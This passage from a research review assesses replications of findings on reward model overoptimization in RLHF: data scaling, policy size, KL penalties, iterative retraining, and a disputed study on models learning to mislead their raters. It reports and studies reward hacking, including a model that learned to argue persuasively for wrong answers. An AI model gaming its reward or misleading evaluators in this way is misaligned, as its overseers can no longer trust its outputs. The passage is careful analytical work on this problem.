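where M is the number of comparisons and f is one of four functions. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the share of variation explained (R²) was 0.571 for M, 0.803 for √M, 0.990 for log M and 0.992 for √(log M).

The first two functions clearly fail, so returns from extra data diminish very quickly. Choosing between the last two is much harder. The table shows six of the ten settings, with p-values adjusted for multiple tests. *Reweighting* approximates KL-penalized training by giving more weight to existing responses with high proxy scores.

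| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | R², √(log M) | R², log M | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.392 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

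With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) and log M are statistically tied, and log M does slightly better when the labels are noisy. The evidence for √(log M) comes from the two larger proxies with clean labels, where it predicted peak gains significantly better than log M under both optimization methods. The abstract reports an R² of 97% to 99%, but that range excludes the noisy settings, where R² was about 95% to 96%.

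The near-tie is expected because the two functions are almost the same over this range. Aouad and colleagues spaced their ten dataset sizes evenly in √(log M), and at those sizes the squared correlation between √(log M) and log M is 0.998. Even ten times more data would barely separate them. If both curves pass through the measured peak gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) predicts that the total rise from 600 to 3 million comparisons would be 30% larger than the rise measured from 600 to 300,000, and log M predicts 37% larger.

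The theory behind the fit favors √(log M) because its limit on the gain grows roughly that way. But the fitted curve has a free constant and a free slope, and Aouad and colleagues do not compare the slope with the theoretical limit, so they roughly confirmed the predicted shape of the curve but not its size.

The study increased M only by adding prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The effect of collecting more comparisons for the same prompts could follow a different law.

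One detail from 2022 that did not reappear is that proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The straight-line fit of Aouad and colleagues starts at 600 comparisons and shows no obvious threshold, perhaps because their proxies were newer and mostly larger. The 2022 team had doubts too, because they found that larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to do better than this, which contradicted some of OpenAI's internal results.

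### Policy size

The claim that policy size barely affects overoptimization still rests on tests of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues tried both policies with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model and a 3-billion-parameter one, and got similar results. They called this a brief exploration and warned that testing more sizes might reveal a trend.

Later researchers have sometimes relied on the claim without testing it. Wolf and colleagues cite it as one reason for choosing a policy of only 410 million parameters.

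The direct alignment study found a strong effect of size. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point than the larger models under the same penalties, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. This does not contradict the 2022 result, because direct alignment has no separate proxy. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

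r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, so the result could reflect the benefit of a larger proxy reward model, which Gao and colleagues also found.

Coste and colleagues mention contrary evidence from a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which examined several reinforcement learning environments and found some proxies that only the more capable policies exploited. Two language models from the same family may both have been too weak to find such exploits. A better test would optimize policies of many sizes and widely different abilities against the same proxy.

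### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient λ while keeping the policy and proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A run with a penalty settled at a gold score that a run without one also reached before moving further, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The researchers warned that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings.

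For Coste and colleagues' single reward models, the penalty of λ = 0.2 that removed the decline also lowered gold reward. Stopping training too early would also prevent the decline at the expense of gold reward. On the earlier illustrative reinforcement learning curve, which peaks at about 403 nats, a penalty that held the policy at 100 nats would prevent any decline and give 85% of the peak gain, while one that held it at 20 nats would give only 56%.

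Researchers could test whether stopping early and using a stronger KL penalty are equivalent by comparing gold reward at equal KL distances, with and without the penalty. Coste and colleagues plotted runs at several values of λ, but their squared KL estimator can put policies in the wrong order of distance, so small gaps between the curves would be weak evidence. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" fits one set of curves to fully trained models and another to those models plus checkpoints from earlier in training. If the two methods are equivalent, both kinds of model should fall on the same curve. The paper does not report separate errors for them, but calculating those errors from the existing data would be a promising test.

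### Repeated rounds of training

Gao and colleagues also predicted that retraining the proxy on fresh preferences would add βd log k to the gold gain, where k is the number of proxies. The second proxy should therefore add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the AlpacaFarm gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used 70- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models as proxies and a very weak KL penalty (λ = 0.0001). Most results come from eight random seeds, unusually many for this literature.

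Overoptimization generally became milder with each round, though for most methods the gains shrank after the third. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design. Training each proxy on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each round was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already overoptimized.

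The shrinking gains resemble the predicted pattern, but the experiment does not test the formula. The prediction assumes that distances add up from round to round, but they do not when the policy restarts each time. It also assumes α and β stay the same, but a proxy trained on all earlier preferences has four times as much data by the last round.

The growing dataset also makes it harder to say why the extra rounds helped. The first proxy was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, which would have been too few in the 2022 experiment, so some of the later improvement may come from having more data, whether or not it was fresh. Wolf and colleagues included a condition that kept the dataset the same size by sampling from every round. When each policy also continued from the previous one, this condition gave the worst results of all.

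### A rebuilt summarization pipeline

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline for summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models and four random seeds. It reproduced the general trend that larger models write better summaries after training, and its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

The reproduction required about twenty implementation details, several of which affect the values on the axes of an overoptimization plot. One is to turn off *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same response slightly different probabilities each time, so its measured distance from an identical copy is not zero. Another is to assign a fixed low score, instead of the reward model's score, to summaries that reach the length limit before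 ending. Two teams that use the same reward model but score unfinished responses differently are therefore optimizing different proxies.

The seed also mattered, since two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted much too far. When a study has only one run per setting, as the direct alignment study does, readers cannot distinguish the effect of a bad seed from an effect of model size.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

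The most direct dispute over reproduction concerns *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right. They said this happened under a standard training pipeline, without the developers intending it.

Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, then compared the judgments with the true answers. The tasks were questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks.

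Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and began by rerunning the story task with the original code. In this task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They used the version in which a general reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the arguments. They reproduced the main simulated result, with proxy reward rising while accuracy fell slightly.

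The trained models also behaved strangely. They gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The supplied starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. This led the team to inspect the code, where they found two problems:

- The program cut each story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that the shortened story was not enough to settle the answer in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples.
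- The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. It could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check it.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also revised the reward model's prompt. Finally, they ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the information that had originally been missing.

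| Run | Story available | Policy and prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 2, answer first | About 52% to about 50% |
| All changes | Complete for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | 49% to 72% |
| Information removed again | Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Stayed near chance, no hacking |

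With all the changes, proxy reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original result. An appendix reports that accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, with no explanation of the different starting point. The improvement is large from either starting point.

The post attributes the simulated hacking entirely to the missing information, but the third run showed no hacking even though that information was missing. Either the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, and the team did not test which. They argue that the original result is fragile either way. The missing information does explain why the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

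Whether a run counts as hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count a run as hacking if proxy reward rises and accuracy falls. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by about two percentage points, to the level of guessing. A model that always gives the same letter would also score about 50% if the correct answers were evenly divided between A and B. The original run meets the definition and the third run does not, although both models ended up close to chance.

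The original authors disagree with the criticism. In a reply published with an earlier version of the post, they say they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed human supervision. They still regard the effect on human raters as unintended because they did not prompt the models to deceive people, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They say shortened inputs are common in popular training software, particularly for companies that cannot afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long document either.

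Chandna and colleagues respond to part of this in the post. The paper did not mention these choices, and the earlier work that inspired them gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply is reasonable as an argument that flawed supervision is worth studying, but less convincing as a defense of the word "standard", because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally make sure the model could read enough of the story to find them.

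The failed replication is also narrow. Each run with full stories took eight A100 GPUs about three days, so the team tested only one version of one task. They did not repeat the human study or test the reward model that Wen and colleagues had trained specifically for the story task, although that model lacked the same information. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

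### The record for each finding

| Finding | Status | What stayed the same in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward rises and then falls | Several teams reproduced the shape; some proxies show no decline | Coste and colleagues kept the synthetic design but changed the models, data and label noise |
| The fitted forms hold | Partly supported; a quadratic in d fits the direct alignment results about as well | The formula, with win rates in place of gold scores |
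| Larger proxies help | Coste and colleagues reproduced the shape | Policy, gold model and 46,000 training pairs |
| More preference data helps | Reproduced; √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart | Gold model, evaluation prompts and 300 comparisons per training prompt |
| Policy size barely matters | Still based on two sizes; direct alignment shows an effect of size, but it has no separate proxy | Dataset, judge and penalty strengths |
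| A KL penalty acts like early stopping | No clear retest; the results of Coste and colleagues are compatible with it | Policy, proxies and number of PPO steps |
| Retraining the proxy helps | Wolf and colleagues support the direction; the formula remains untested | Gold model, PPO steps and λ in every round |
| Summaries improve with model size after RLHF | The 2024 rebuild reproduced the trend | Task and overall pipeline, with Pythia models instead of OpenAI's |
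| RLHF teaches models to mislead raters | Disputed; the simulated result reappeared with the original code but not after the changes; nobody in the dispute reran the human study | Story task and general type of reward model |
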